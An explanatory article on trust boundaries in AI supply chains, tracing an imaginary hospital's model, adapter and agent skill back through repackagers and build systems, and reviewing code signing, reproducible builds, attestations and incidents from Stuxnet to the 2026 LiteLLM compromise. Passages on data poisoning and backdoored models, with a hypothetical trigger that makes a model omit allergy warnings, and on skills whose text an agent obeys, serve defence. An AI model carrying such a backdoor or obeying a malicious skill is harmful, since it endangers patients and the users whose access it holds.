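# Trust boundaries in AI supply chains: what can be verified about plug-ins, model weights, training data and component behaviour

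## What an AI system is built from and where trust is placed

An AI supply chain consists of everything other people contribute to a working AI system, directly or indirectly: code libraries, training data, trained models, add-ons for those models, and the websites and companies that distribute them. Almost no one makes all of these alone. A company with a chatbot on its website has typically written a small amount of code and taken the rest from software projects, model developers and hosting sites it doesn't control. Supply-chain security means verifying that these parts are what they are supposed to be and limiting the damage when they aren't.

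Most of the supply-chain problem predates AI. An AI system is software, so it is exposed to the tampered downloads and hijacked libraries that programmers have dealt with for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds some dependencies that come with AI development: data collection and scoring, models trained by third parties, and third-party plug-ins.

A trust boundary is the point where something that another party makes or runs enters a system. The receiving organisation usually checks some of it and takes the rest on trust. Most things that cross the boundary are artifacts, meaning stored objects such as a package, a dataset or a model file.

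### A hospital and its suppliers

An imaginary hospital wants a chat assistant to draft discharge letters. It doesn't want to send patient notes to an outside company, so it chooses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. There are 70 billion of them at two bytes each, so the original model takes up 140 GB, more than the hospital's machine can hold. The IT department therefore downloads a quantized copy, in which someone has stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and which takes up about 35 GB. It then adds an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the model. An outside company trained the adapter on clinical letters.

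The hospital also wants the model to work as an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as looking up a medication list and filing the finished letter. To add these abilities, the IT department installs a skill from an online marketplace. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder that holds a text file called SKILL.md and any scripts the author chose to include. Installing it means copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. From then on, the agent follows the text as instructions and runs the scripts as programs, with all the access it already had, including access to patient records.

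The model, the quantized copy and the adapter all have counterparts in published clinical work. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, recommend local models for many skin clinics, partly for privacy and partly because vendors of hosted models change or retire versions that a clinic has already validated. The file sizes above come from their paper, which also names Ollama and LM Studio as standalone programs that run such models on an ordinary computer. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists top-ranked Chinese hospitals, including Peking Union Medical College Hospital, that run the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on their own premises. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* used a quantized variant of the model Mistral 7B from Hugging Face,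 the largest model hub (a site that hosts models and datasets for download). In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, an emergency-department team trained its own adapter on 450 annotated clinical records and quantized the model from about 16 GB to 4 GB. Because the team made the adapter itself, it had one supplier fewer than the imaginary hospital.

The hospital has more suppliers than one would guess from its four downloads. In the table, the tokenizer cuts text into the units a model processes, and the chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

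| Part | Who made it | Trust boundaries it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Authors of web pages, dataset compilers, annotators | Into the model developer's training run |
| Original weights, tokenizer, chat template | The model developer | Onto the repackager's computer |
| Quantized copy | A repackager, perhaps a volunteer group | Onto the model hub, then onto the hospital's server |
| Adapter | An outside company, using letters that clinicians wrote | Onto the model hub, then onto the hospital's server |
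| Program that runs the model, with its libraries | The program's maintainers and the authors of every package it pulls in | Through package registries onto the hospital's server |
| Operating system and graphics-chip drivers | An operating-system vendor and a chip maker | Onto the hospital's server |
| Skill | A marketplace publisher | Onto the marketplace, then into the agent's session |

Repackagers, who convert and redistribute existing models, are easy to overlook. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries who train no base models and mainly convert other people's. Three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The converted models usually keep the original's name. In *The Grand Software Supply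 Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that people do this with quantized models, even though a quantized model is a different object with different numerical behaviour. A hospital may therefore believe it is running the developer's model when it is running a third party's conversion.

The chain can also be longer than the table shows. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, connecting each fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) to its parent. They found large lineages of very different sizes. The "original" model in the hospital's case may itself have been fine-tuned from another.

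### Parts that people can read and parts that they can't

Cesarano and Monperrus divide these artifacts into two classes. Symbolic artifacts specify behaviour through logic that a person or a machine wrote: training scripts, prompt templates, container images and configuration files. People can find out what they do by reading them or regenerating them from source. Trained artifacts hold behaviour in learned numbers, and nobody can work out what they do by looking at those numbers. The hospital's quantized model and its adapter are both trained artifacts.

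The difference between code and model weights affects how easily an attacker can hide malicious behaviour. Data poisoning means planting training examples to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. NIST gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label an attacker wants, and notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. In the hospital, the trigger might be one drug's brand name, and the hidden behaviour might be leaving out an allergy warning. A reviewer could in principle find the lines of a script that did this, but a weight file has no such lines, so researchers have had to look for backdoors by experiment.

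SKILL.md fits this division imperfectly. It is plain text, so it counts as symbolic and anyone can read it, but its effect depends on how a trained model interprets it, which people can't determine by reading the file.

Being able to read the code also doesn't mean that anyone has read it. To show how much code there is, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, from gathering data to monitoring the finished service, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog or a system paper, documented its use in production. That left 48 projects, and they fixed each one at a released version. They used the standard package managers to find all the packages each project requires, directly or through other packages, and counted lines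 of code, excluding comments, blank lines, and generated or copied-in files.

The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, they rely on 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, roughly 392 million in all. An operator who chooses these projects therefore also takes on nearly four times as much code from their dependencies.

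For components in C and C++, those figures count only direct dependencies, and they omit anything a program needs only while running, such as graphics drivers. But the stack includes a project for every job, and the hospital does only a few of those jobs itself. It runs a model but never trains one from scratch. Much of the remaining code runs on its suppliers' machines, where it helped produce the files the hospital downloads. I think 392 million is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate of the code behind a system like the hospital's, but far too high for the code on the hospital's server.

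### Hash, signature, certificate, attestation

Reading everything is out of the question, so checks mostly rest on a few devices from cryptography. They build on one another.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whether the file holds one sentence or 35 GB of weights, and a change to any bit of the file changes the hash. The hospital can compute the hash of the model it received and compare it with the hash that the repackager published. If they match, the hospital has the file that the published hash was computed from. But if the published hash is on the same web page as the download, an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

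A digital signature closes that gap. The repackager generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one. Its software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches these exact bytes, but producing a matching signature requires the private key. An intruder who can edit the web page can still swap the file but can't sign the replacement with the repackager's key.

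The hospital still has to know whose public key it is holding. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, and a certificate authority is an organisation that issues certificates. Web browsers depend on certificates, and Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a design note included with an open-source program for public logs, uses them as its worked example. An authority should issue a certificate for a web address only when the owner of the address asks for one. The browser cannot tell whether the owner asked. It accepts the certificate if the browser's maker has approved the authority, and only the owner can discover that the certificate was issued without a request.

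An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. It contains the artifact's hash, which identifies the exact object, and whatever the signer wants to record, such as how the artifact was built or how it scored on a test. The attestor is the person, company, build service or chip that others must trust in order to rely on the statement.

### Three kinds of claim

What can an attestor put on record about a model? CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among others, has three kinds of claim. In slightly simplified wording:

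- Integrity: model X has this hash, as attested by identity A.
- Provenance: model X came out of process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A.
- Property: model X has property P, as attested by identity A. The property might be a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

The first two are familiar from ordinary software, where this kind of provenance developed around the build process. CoSAI added the third because a model's behaviour is very hard to infer from anything else.

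A valid signature proves that the signer made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Under CoSAI's procedure, the recipient therefore decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and only then believes the content. If the claim later turns out to be false, the recipient trusts the signer less. Suppose the hospital finds an attestation that its quantized model passed a medical exam. It has good reason to believe the claim if a university clinic signed it after testing that exact file, less reason if the repackager signed it, and none if the hospital can't tell who the signer is. Nahm and colleagues similarly warn clinics to validate the exact quantized variant they will use, since compression can degrade a model. A score attested for the 140 GB original doesn't carry over to the 35 GB copy.

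Trusting a signer also means trusting it to keep its private key secure. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of an imaginary phone maker that signs its software updates. A thief with the company's private key can sign a malicious update, and the phones will accept it. The guide recommends publishing every signed release in a log and identifying who could detect a lie in each part of the company's claim about a release. Only the company knows whether it released a file with a given hash, but anyone can see whether two releases have the same version number, and an outside security firm can examine the update for malware.

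The same exercise gives uneven results for the hospital's model. The hospital can recompute the hash itself, though only the repackager knows whether it meant to release that file. The hospital could also rerun a benchmark if it had the test questions. Provenance is the hardest to check. Two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so an outsider can't repeat the training and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that signed provenance shifts trust from the artifact to the attestor. An attacker who controls the training machines can obtain a valid attestation for a poisoned model.

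CoSAI distinguishes a claim signed at the end of training from the same claim signed at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Both signatures would be valid, but the later one would cover the altered file.

### Four questions, asked outward

Any check on any of these parts can therefore face the same four questions:

1. What is claimed?
2. Who vouches for it?
3. Which attacker does the check stop?
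4. Which attacker does it not stop?

The hospital's simplest check is to compare the model's hash with the one on the download page. A match is meant to show that the file is the one the page lists, but the hospital has to trust the hub and whoever controls the repackager's account. The check detects accidental damage and tampering on the way to the hospital, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over the account. A signature checked with a key that the hospital obtained elsewhere does, unless the same break-in also gave the intruder access to the signing key. Even a signature doesn't protect against a dishonest repackager, or an honest one who converted a model that already had a backdoor.

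The answers to the fourth question are the account, the repackager, the developer and the developer's data, each further from the hospital's server than the one before. Here, "outward" means in that direction, from the installed file back to the people and processes that produced it. Checks have spread roughly outward since the 1990s, when they began with signatures on downloaded plug-ins. Tests of a model's behaviour are an exception, because the hospital can run them itself without knowing who supplied or produced the model.

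The further up the supply chain a question reaches, the less the hospital can check for itself and the more it depends on other people's statements, which often don't exist. Longpre and colleagues had annotators examine each week's most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which together made up about half of all downloads there. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3% of those downloads in 2022 and about 39% by 2025.

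## From 1996: signing plug-ins and other downloaded code

People can find out what a script does by reading it, but most programs don't run in the form their authors wrote. A compiler first translates the source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, the machine code that a processor executes. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture that a compiler can produce a harmful binary from harmless source code.

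### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) built the attack from three parts. The first is a self-reproducing program, which prints an exact copy of its own source. It can include any amount of extra text, which it also copies.

The second part depends on the C compiler being written in C, so that each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want C to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it once. The new binary can translate `\v`, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number is gone from the source, but every later binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

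Thompson then used the same trick to hide something harmful. He made the compiler recognise the source of the Unix login program and insert code that accepted a password he knew, alongside the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second insertion, which used the self-reproducing program to add both insertions whenever the compiler recognised its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler and deleted both insertions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source produced a doctored compiler, which still added the second password when it compiled the clean login source.

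A reviewer can therefore learn what a binary does from its source code only if nobody has tampered with the tools that translated it. Recompiling doesn't help if the reviewer uses the same compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have tampered with an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, where the change would be even harder to find.

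Thompson had read of the possibility in an Air Force review of Multics, an older operating system, but could no longer trace the review. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, identifies it as a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. He recalled in 2021 that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte at each recompilation. The group noticed and tinkered until the self-copying broke, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what they had found. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* corrects Wheeler's earlier statement that nobody there detected the attack.

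### Checking one compiler with another

The attack assumes that the victim has only one compiler. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second one as a check, and David A. Wheeler developed the idea in 2005 in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Here A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its supposed source, and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the tester has to find out why before going on.
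2. Compile S with T, and call the result X. X will normally look nothing like A, because T generates different machine code. But if S really is A's source, X behaves as A should.
3. Compile S again, this time with X, and compare the result with A bit for bit.

If A contains no hidden code, A and X are two versions of the same compiler, so they turn the same source into the same output and the files match. If A contains hidden code that S doesn't, the files differ, because A wasn't used in steps 2 and 3 and so couldn't insert anything.

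Wheeler lists four assumptions. T and the machine it runs on must not contain hidden code that affects S in the same way as any hidden code in A. T must give every construct used in S the meaning that S relies on. Compiler options and other inputs must match. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, producing the same output from the same input. Reproducible builds later required the same of ordinary software.

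Most of the security depends on the assumption about hidden code, and that assumption is easier to meet than it sounds. The compiler T can be slow, buggy or even malicious in some unrelated way. The defender chooses T, possibly years after the attack, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick.

Wheeler first ran the test on the Tiny C Compiler, with the widely used GCC as T. His dissertation added a formal proof and tests on GCC and on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, later applied the method and got identical binaries on three systems. Wheeler considers this only a limited gain in confidence, because all three systems used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

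A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If someone has put a backdoor in the source, the binary has it too and the test still passes. But a reviewer can look for the backdoor in the source code, which programmers are used to reading.

### Authenticode and the Java sandbox

Ordinary web users in the 1990s weren't going to check software by compiling it twice. Web pages had begun to include ready-to-run programs, and Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997) observed that users often didn't know the code was there. The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggested another approach, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software," but users can do that only if they know who those people are.

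Microsoft (1996) announced on 7 August that its signing system, Authenticode, was available for Internet Explorer 3.0. It covered several kinds of program, including ActiveX controls, which were plug-ins that the browser downloaded and ran when a page needed them. A developer applied to the certificate authority VeriSign, which checked the applicant's identity and issued a certificate for $20 to an individual or $400 to a company. The developer then signed the control. The browser checked the signature, told the user who the publisher was and warned them if the file had changed since it was signed.

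An ActiveX control in machine code could do nearly anything other programs on the computer could do, such as scan the hard drive or switch the machine off. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a chapter of a web security handbook, describes the signature check for such controls as a simple choice between downloading and not downloading. The browser made the check only at download, and once installed, a control had unrestricted access.

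Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, took the opposite approach. O'Reilly's *Original Basic Security Architecture* explains that the first version of Java confined every downloaded applet (a small program in a web page) to a sandbox, because users might not know who wrote the applet. An applet ordinarily couldn't read or write files on the user's computer. It could open network connections only to the computer it came from, and it couldn't load libraries of machine code, which would have let it bypass the other rules.

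Applets arrived as bytecode, instructions for a simulated computer called the Java virtual machine, so the browser never passed them directly to the processor. Artima's *Java's Security Architecture* names four parts that had to work together: safety features in the virtual machine and the language, a class loader that brought code in, a verifier that checked it, and a security manager that allowed or refused requests such as opening a file. A gap in any of them could let an applet escape its restrictions.

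These limits applied no matter who wrote the applet, so they protected users from strangers but also restricted developers the users trusted. An applet that can't open files, for example, is of little use as a word processor. Microsoft argued for signing on the grounds that a program that needs to do more than a sandbox allows should at least have an accountable publisher.

### Valid signatures on harmful code

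Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, soon tested how well accountability protected users. His ActiveX control, Exploder, waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and switched off computers whose power management allowed it. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) dates the unsigned version to 17 June. In August Gonzalez (1996) reported on a mailing list that a test version of Internet Explorer had warned him that the control was unsigned and might contain viruses. By 23 August McLain had validly signed the control with an individual certificate from VeriSign, but it still switched computers off.

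Microsoft replied that Authenticode gives users proof of the publisher's identity, so that they know whom to hold responsible, but doesn't verify that software is free of bugs or malicious intent. VeriSign and Microsoft accused McLain of breaking the pledge that software publishers made, and after several weeks of argument VeriSign revoked his certificate. According to O'Reilly, VeriSign had never before revoked a certificate without the holder's permission. The revocation did little for people using Internet Explorer 3.0, which couldn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. Version 3.0.1 could, if the user had turned that check on.

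Defenders of ActiveX said the system had worked, since VeriSign had identified McLain and withdrawn his certificate. Opponents answered that McLain had announced what his control did, and that a real attacker would have hidden it. The opponents had the stronger argument. Accountability comes after the damage, and it works only on people who can be found and have something to lose. O'Reilly also points out that a running control could erase or edit the records that would identify it.

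McLain signed under his own name, but a certificate can also be issued to an impostor. In January 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who had falsely claimed to work there, as Microsoft disclosed in a security bulletin. Code signed with them would have carried Microsoft's name without the company's involvement. The cryptography was sound, but VeriSign had tied the key to the wrong person.

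### Stuxnet and the stolen certificates

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, was designed to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran, by reprogramming its controllers. To hide its files on Windows computers, it installed drivers, which are programs that run as part of the operating system. An unsigned driver would have looked suspicious, so the attackers signed theirs with certificates belonging to two real Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. This meant they did not have to submit a false application to an authority.

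Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) gives the dates. The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's certificate on 25 January 2010, and VeriSign revoked the certificate on 16 July, nearly six months later. The next day ESET (2010) identified a new Stuxnet driver with similar functions, signed with JMicron's certificate. VeriSign revoked that certificate on 22 July.

Nobody has established how the attackers got the signing keys. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so Symantec speculated that someone had physically entered the premises. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, from the security company Kaspersky, suggested an insider or a password-stealing program.

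Revocation did even less here than it had for Exploder. Securelist explained that Stuxnet's signed drivers would still load without any warning, and that the attackers had lost only the ability to sign new ones. Leaving old signatures valid kept Stuxnet's drivers working, but it also protected the genuine drivers that Realtek had signed with the same certificate and that were in use all over the world. Securelist had warned before the revocation that recalling the certificate would make an enormous amount of Realtek's software unusable.

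### Proof-carrying code

Another line of research tried to make the author's identity irrelevant without confining the program while it ran. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula objected to relying on signatures because even trusted people, and compilers written by them, make mistakes or occasionally act maliciously. In his scheme, the user publishes a safety policy, a statement in formal logic of what a program may do. The author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer checks the proof and then runs the program at full speed.

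Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give an example that is small enough to follow through. An operating system's kernel, its innermost part, keeps a table with an entry for each user program. An entry consists of a tag followed by a data word, and user code may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. If the entry starts at address a, the kernel guarantees the following before it runs any user code:

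> readable(a) and readable(a + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8))

The user code is a short program that reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes to the data word. A simple procedure works backwards from the end of the program and collects what each instruction needs in order to be safe. The write needs writable(a + 8). The test before it means that this has to hold only when the tag isn't zero. The read at the start needs readable(a). Together they make up the safety condition:

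> readable(a) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8))

This condition follows directly from the kernel's guarantee, and the proof lists the steps. If the program's author leaves out the test, the condition becomes "readable(a) and writable(a + 8)". That doesn't follow from the guarantee, because the tag might be zero, so no valid proof exists and the kernel rejects the program.

The kernel computes the condition itself from the code it received, so an author can't attach a proof about some other program. If someone alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The user has to trust the policy and a short proof checker, but not the author, a certificate authority or the author's compiler. Because the proof concerns the binary and not the source, an attacker can't use Thompson's method to hide a policy violation in the compiled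 code.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and pick out the network traffic an application requests. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then needed no safety checks while running, and Necula reports that they were ten times faster than equivalent filters in the standard system, which interpreted each instruction.

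Producing the proofs is the hard part. The packet filters had no loops, and the researchers could generate their proofs automatically. For a program with loops, someone has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding one is hard in general. Necula doubted that this method would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that, while translating a program, would generate proofs of properties the source language already guaranteed.

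Memory safety suits the method because it can be checked one instruction at a time, by asking whether the program may read or write at a given address. The check doesn't require knowing what the program is for. Other properties can be checked too if someone can state them as precisely, and Necula and Lee mention limits on resource use and a rule that a program must release any lock it has taken. But there is no equally precise statement of "this program does nothing its user would object to". Thompson's doctored login program could pass a memory-safety check, because accepting a second password need not involve any forbidden address. A policy could exclude Exploder by forbidding programs to shut down the computer, but only if the policy's author had thought of that.

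A proof is also limited by the model of the processor it relies on. Necula and Lee deliberately left timing, caches and interrupts out of theirs, so their proofs don't cover harm that comes through those.

### Identify, confine or prove

By the end of the 1990s there were three strategies for running a stranger's code: identify its author, confine what it can do, or prove that it has a particular property. Authenticode identified authors. It required little of the program, but users had to rely on the publisher's intentions and on how well the publisher protected its signing key. The Java sandbox could confine anonymous code, but it blocked some useful functions and depended on having no security flaws. Proof-carrying code needed neither a trusted author nor a sandbox, but someone had to specify the property exactly and then find the proof.

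In *Mobile code security*, Rubin and Geer (1998) concluded that combining approaches was probably best and noted that signing and sandboxes were already merging. Java 1.1 had added code signing, which let users give chosen applets more freedom. *Securing Java*, a book by Gary McGraw and Edward Felten, describes the sandbox after this change as a default rather than a rule for all applets. An applet allowed out of the sandbox because of its signature could then do harm in the same way as a signed ActiveX control. Plug-ins for AI agents later raised the same choice again between trusting a publisher and restricting what its code can reach.

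## From 2010: checking how software was built

Stuxnet's creators had to steal signing keys, but SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, unknowingly signed malicious code for the attackers who had broken into its systems. The attackers worked inside the automated build environment for the company's Orion platform, where a program called SUNSPOT inserted the code during the build. SolarWinds found that they had not modified its source code repository.

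Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* dates the first signs of this to October 2019, when the attackers apparently practised by adding empty classes to the code. The finished backdoor had almost 4,000 lines. According to an analysis on Google Cloud's website, SolarWinds signed several infected updates between March and May 2020 and posted them on its own update site.

Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because SolarWinds had signed the exact files that contained the backdoor. Reading the source code in the repository wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, just as with Thompson's compiler. In March 2021 SolarWinds revoked the certificate, which it had also used to sign products not known to contain the backdoor.

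Detecting an attack like this takes evidence about the build itself, and some of the tools for that are older than the attack. Nesbitt (2026), in *signing is for the bad days*, finds that several of them are based on the assumption that an attacker has already got into some part of the infrastructure.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, dates from 2010 and deals with the server that distributes software. A server that signs releases automatically needs a signing key online, and anyone who breaks in can then sign whatever they like. TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

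- **Root** lists the valid keys for the other roles. Its own keys stay offline, and changing the list takes signatures from several of them.
- **Targets** lists the available files and their hashes.
- **Snapshot** records which version of these lists is current. Its version numbers only go up.
- **Timestamp** signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is the latest one. This is the only key that has to be online.

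An intruder on the server gets the timestamp key, which can't add a file, change a hash or approve another key. The intruder also can't get users to install an old version with a known flaw, because their software rejects a snapshot number lower than the last one it received. Re-signing the same snapshot can hold back new updates, but only until the other roles' statements expire. To distribute malware, the intruder needs at least the targets key.

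TUF would not have protected SolarWinds' customers. The company intended to release the update, without knowing it was infected, so it would have listed the file's hash under the targets role.

### Rebuilding from source

One way to check a build is to repeat it. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild a release and compare their file's hash with the published one. If Orion's build had been reproducible, an auditor with access to the clean source and an uninfected machine would have got a different hash from that of the file SolarWinds shipped.

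Like Wheeler's compiler test, this only works if the same input always gives the same output. Build outputs often differ because they record the time, a directory name or the order in which the disk lists files. Programmers can remove most of these differences, for example by giving the build tools a fixed date.

The outsider also needs to know what to rebuild. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds packages on its own machines and records the tools and instructions used. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, accept files that maintainers built wherever they liked.

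Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, measured how well an outsider can rebuild published packages using only public information. Their program took 34,005 packages from four registries, worked out the source version and tools for each, rebuilt it and compared the result with the published file. The comparison ignored differences in archive details and in metadata that never runs.

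For PyPI packages without an attestation, the program completed a rebuild 49% of the time, and 65% of those rebuilds matched, giving an overall match rate of about 32%. The equivalent rate is about 27% for npm and 65% for crates.io, the Rust registry, whose packages usually record the source version they came from. All of these rates would be lower for the registries as a whole, because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository.

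Most mismatches had causes other than tampering. The package tidesurf, for example, was originally built with version 3.2.3 of a tool called Cython, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different C code. Because so many untampered packages fail this check, a failure is only weak evidence of tampering.

### A signed record for each step

in-toto, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues published in 2019, takes records of the process as it happens. Nesbitt describes it roughly as follows:

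1. The project's owner signs a layout. It lists the steps, such as fetching the source, building, testing and packaging. It also names the keys allowed to sign for each step and sets rules for how one step's inputs must relate to another's outputs.
2. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a machine, records the hashes of its inputs and outputs and signs that record.
3. The recipient checks that the signatures are valid and that the hashes connect, from the source code to the file received.

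The attacker who put a backdoor in the compression tool xz in 2024 was a trusted maintainer who made the release archives by hand. The backdoored archives contained malicious material that wasn't in the public repository. A layout requiring the packaging step to use exactly the files from the repository would have rejected them. But many honest projects also add generated files at this stage, and they would have to change how they make releases before adopting such a rule.

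To detect the SolarWinds attack, in-toto would have needed a stricter layout. The key for signing the build step would have been on the infected machine, so the attackers could have produced a valid record. Nesbitt points out that a layout can require two independent builders to produce the same output, which again depends on reproducible builds.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge a build record. The current version has these build levels:

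| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how the package came about, possibly unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted build service runs the build and signs the record itself |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps |

At level 3, a malicious script in a project's build can't rewrite the record, but it can still put malware in the package. The record will then correctly name the repository and workflow that produced the malware.

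### Signing without a long-lived key

All these records need signatures, and many volunteer maintainers look after their keys badly. Sigstore relieves them of the job by using a login they already have. Many projects keep their code on GitHub and publish through a workflow, a script that GitHub runs to test, build and upload a release. Signing from a workflow goes like this:

1. The workflow obtains a short-lived statement of its identity from GitHub, naming the repository and the workflow file.
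2. It creates a new key pair. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the identity and issues a certificate for the public key that is valid for ten minutes.
3. The workflow signs the package.
4. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log that only allows additions, and the workflow throws the private key away.

A recipient checks that the certificate names the expected workflow and that the log contains the signature. There is no long-lived key to steal, as there was at Realtek. Maintainers can also search the log for signatures made in their project's name. Model developers later began signing weights with the same system.

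Trusted publishing uses the workflow's identity for uploading as well. Maintainers have traditionally uploaded packages with an API token, a secret that works for anyone who holds it until somebody revokes it. The maintainer instead tells the registry which workflow may publish the package, and the registry gives that workflow a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025.

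In November 2024 PyPI added attestations. Trail of Bits, a security company, helped build them, and its *Attestations* (2024) explains that the designers wanted them on by default, so projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow get them without extra work. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* explains that the default kind shows which trusted publisher uploaded the file, while the fuller SLSA kind links the package to its source code and build system.

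### Ultralytics, December 2024

A serious attack tested the new attestations within a month. Attackers used two methods to get malicious code into four releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for training and running computer-vision models.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first poisoned releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came from Ultralytics' real GitHub workflow. The attackers had tampered with a cache of files that the workflow reused between builds. The workflow built the poisoned package, uploaded it as usual and produced valid attestations for it. Anyone who checked the attestations would have correctly learned that the package came from Ultralytics' own release process.

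The attackers published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old API token that nobody had revoked, possibly left over from before the project switched to trusted publishing. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository.

The difference shortened the investigators' search. They could see from Sigstore's log that the early releases hadn't come from a stolen token, so the malicious code had to be in the repository or enter during the build. That led them to the cache, but it didn't protect people who had already installed the package.

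### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library for calling AI models from many companies through one interface, and some agent frameworks install it automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build process. The company's CEO and CTO, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three decisions in its own account, *Security Townhall Updates*. The build didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it could pick up a compromised one. All build steps shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, which Trivy could read but didn't need.

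On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, soon afterwards, 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the official build. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The GitHub repository did not contain the malicious code. Users of the company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

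FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to report the release to PyPI, and twelve more reports followed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whichever release was newest.

LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because, by its timeline, the first report arrived only after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

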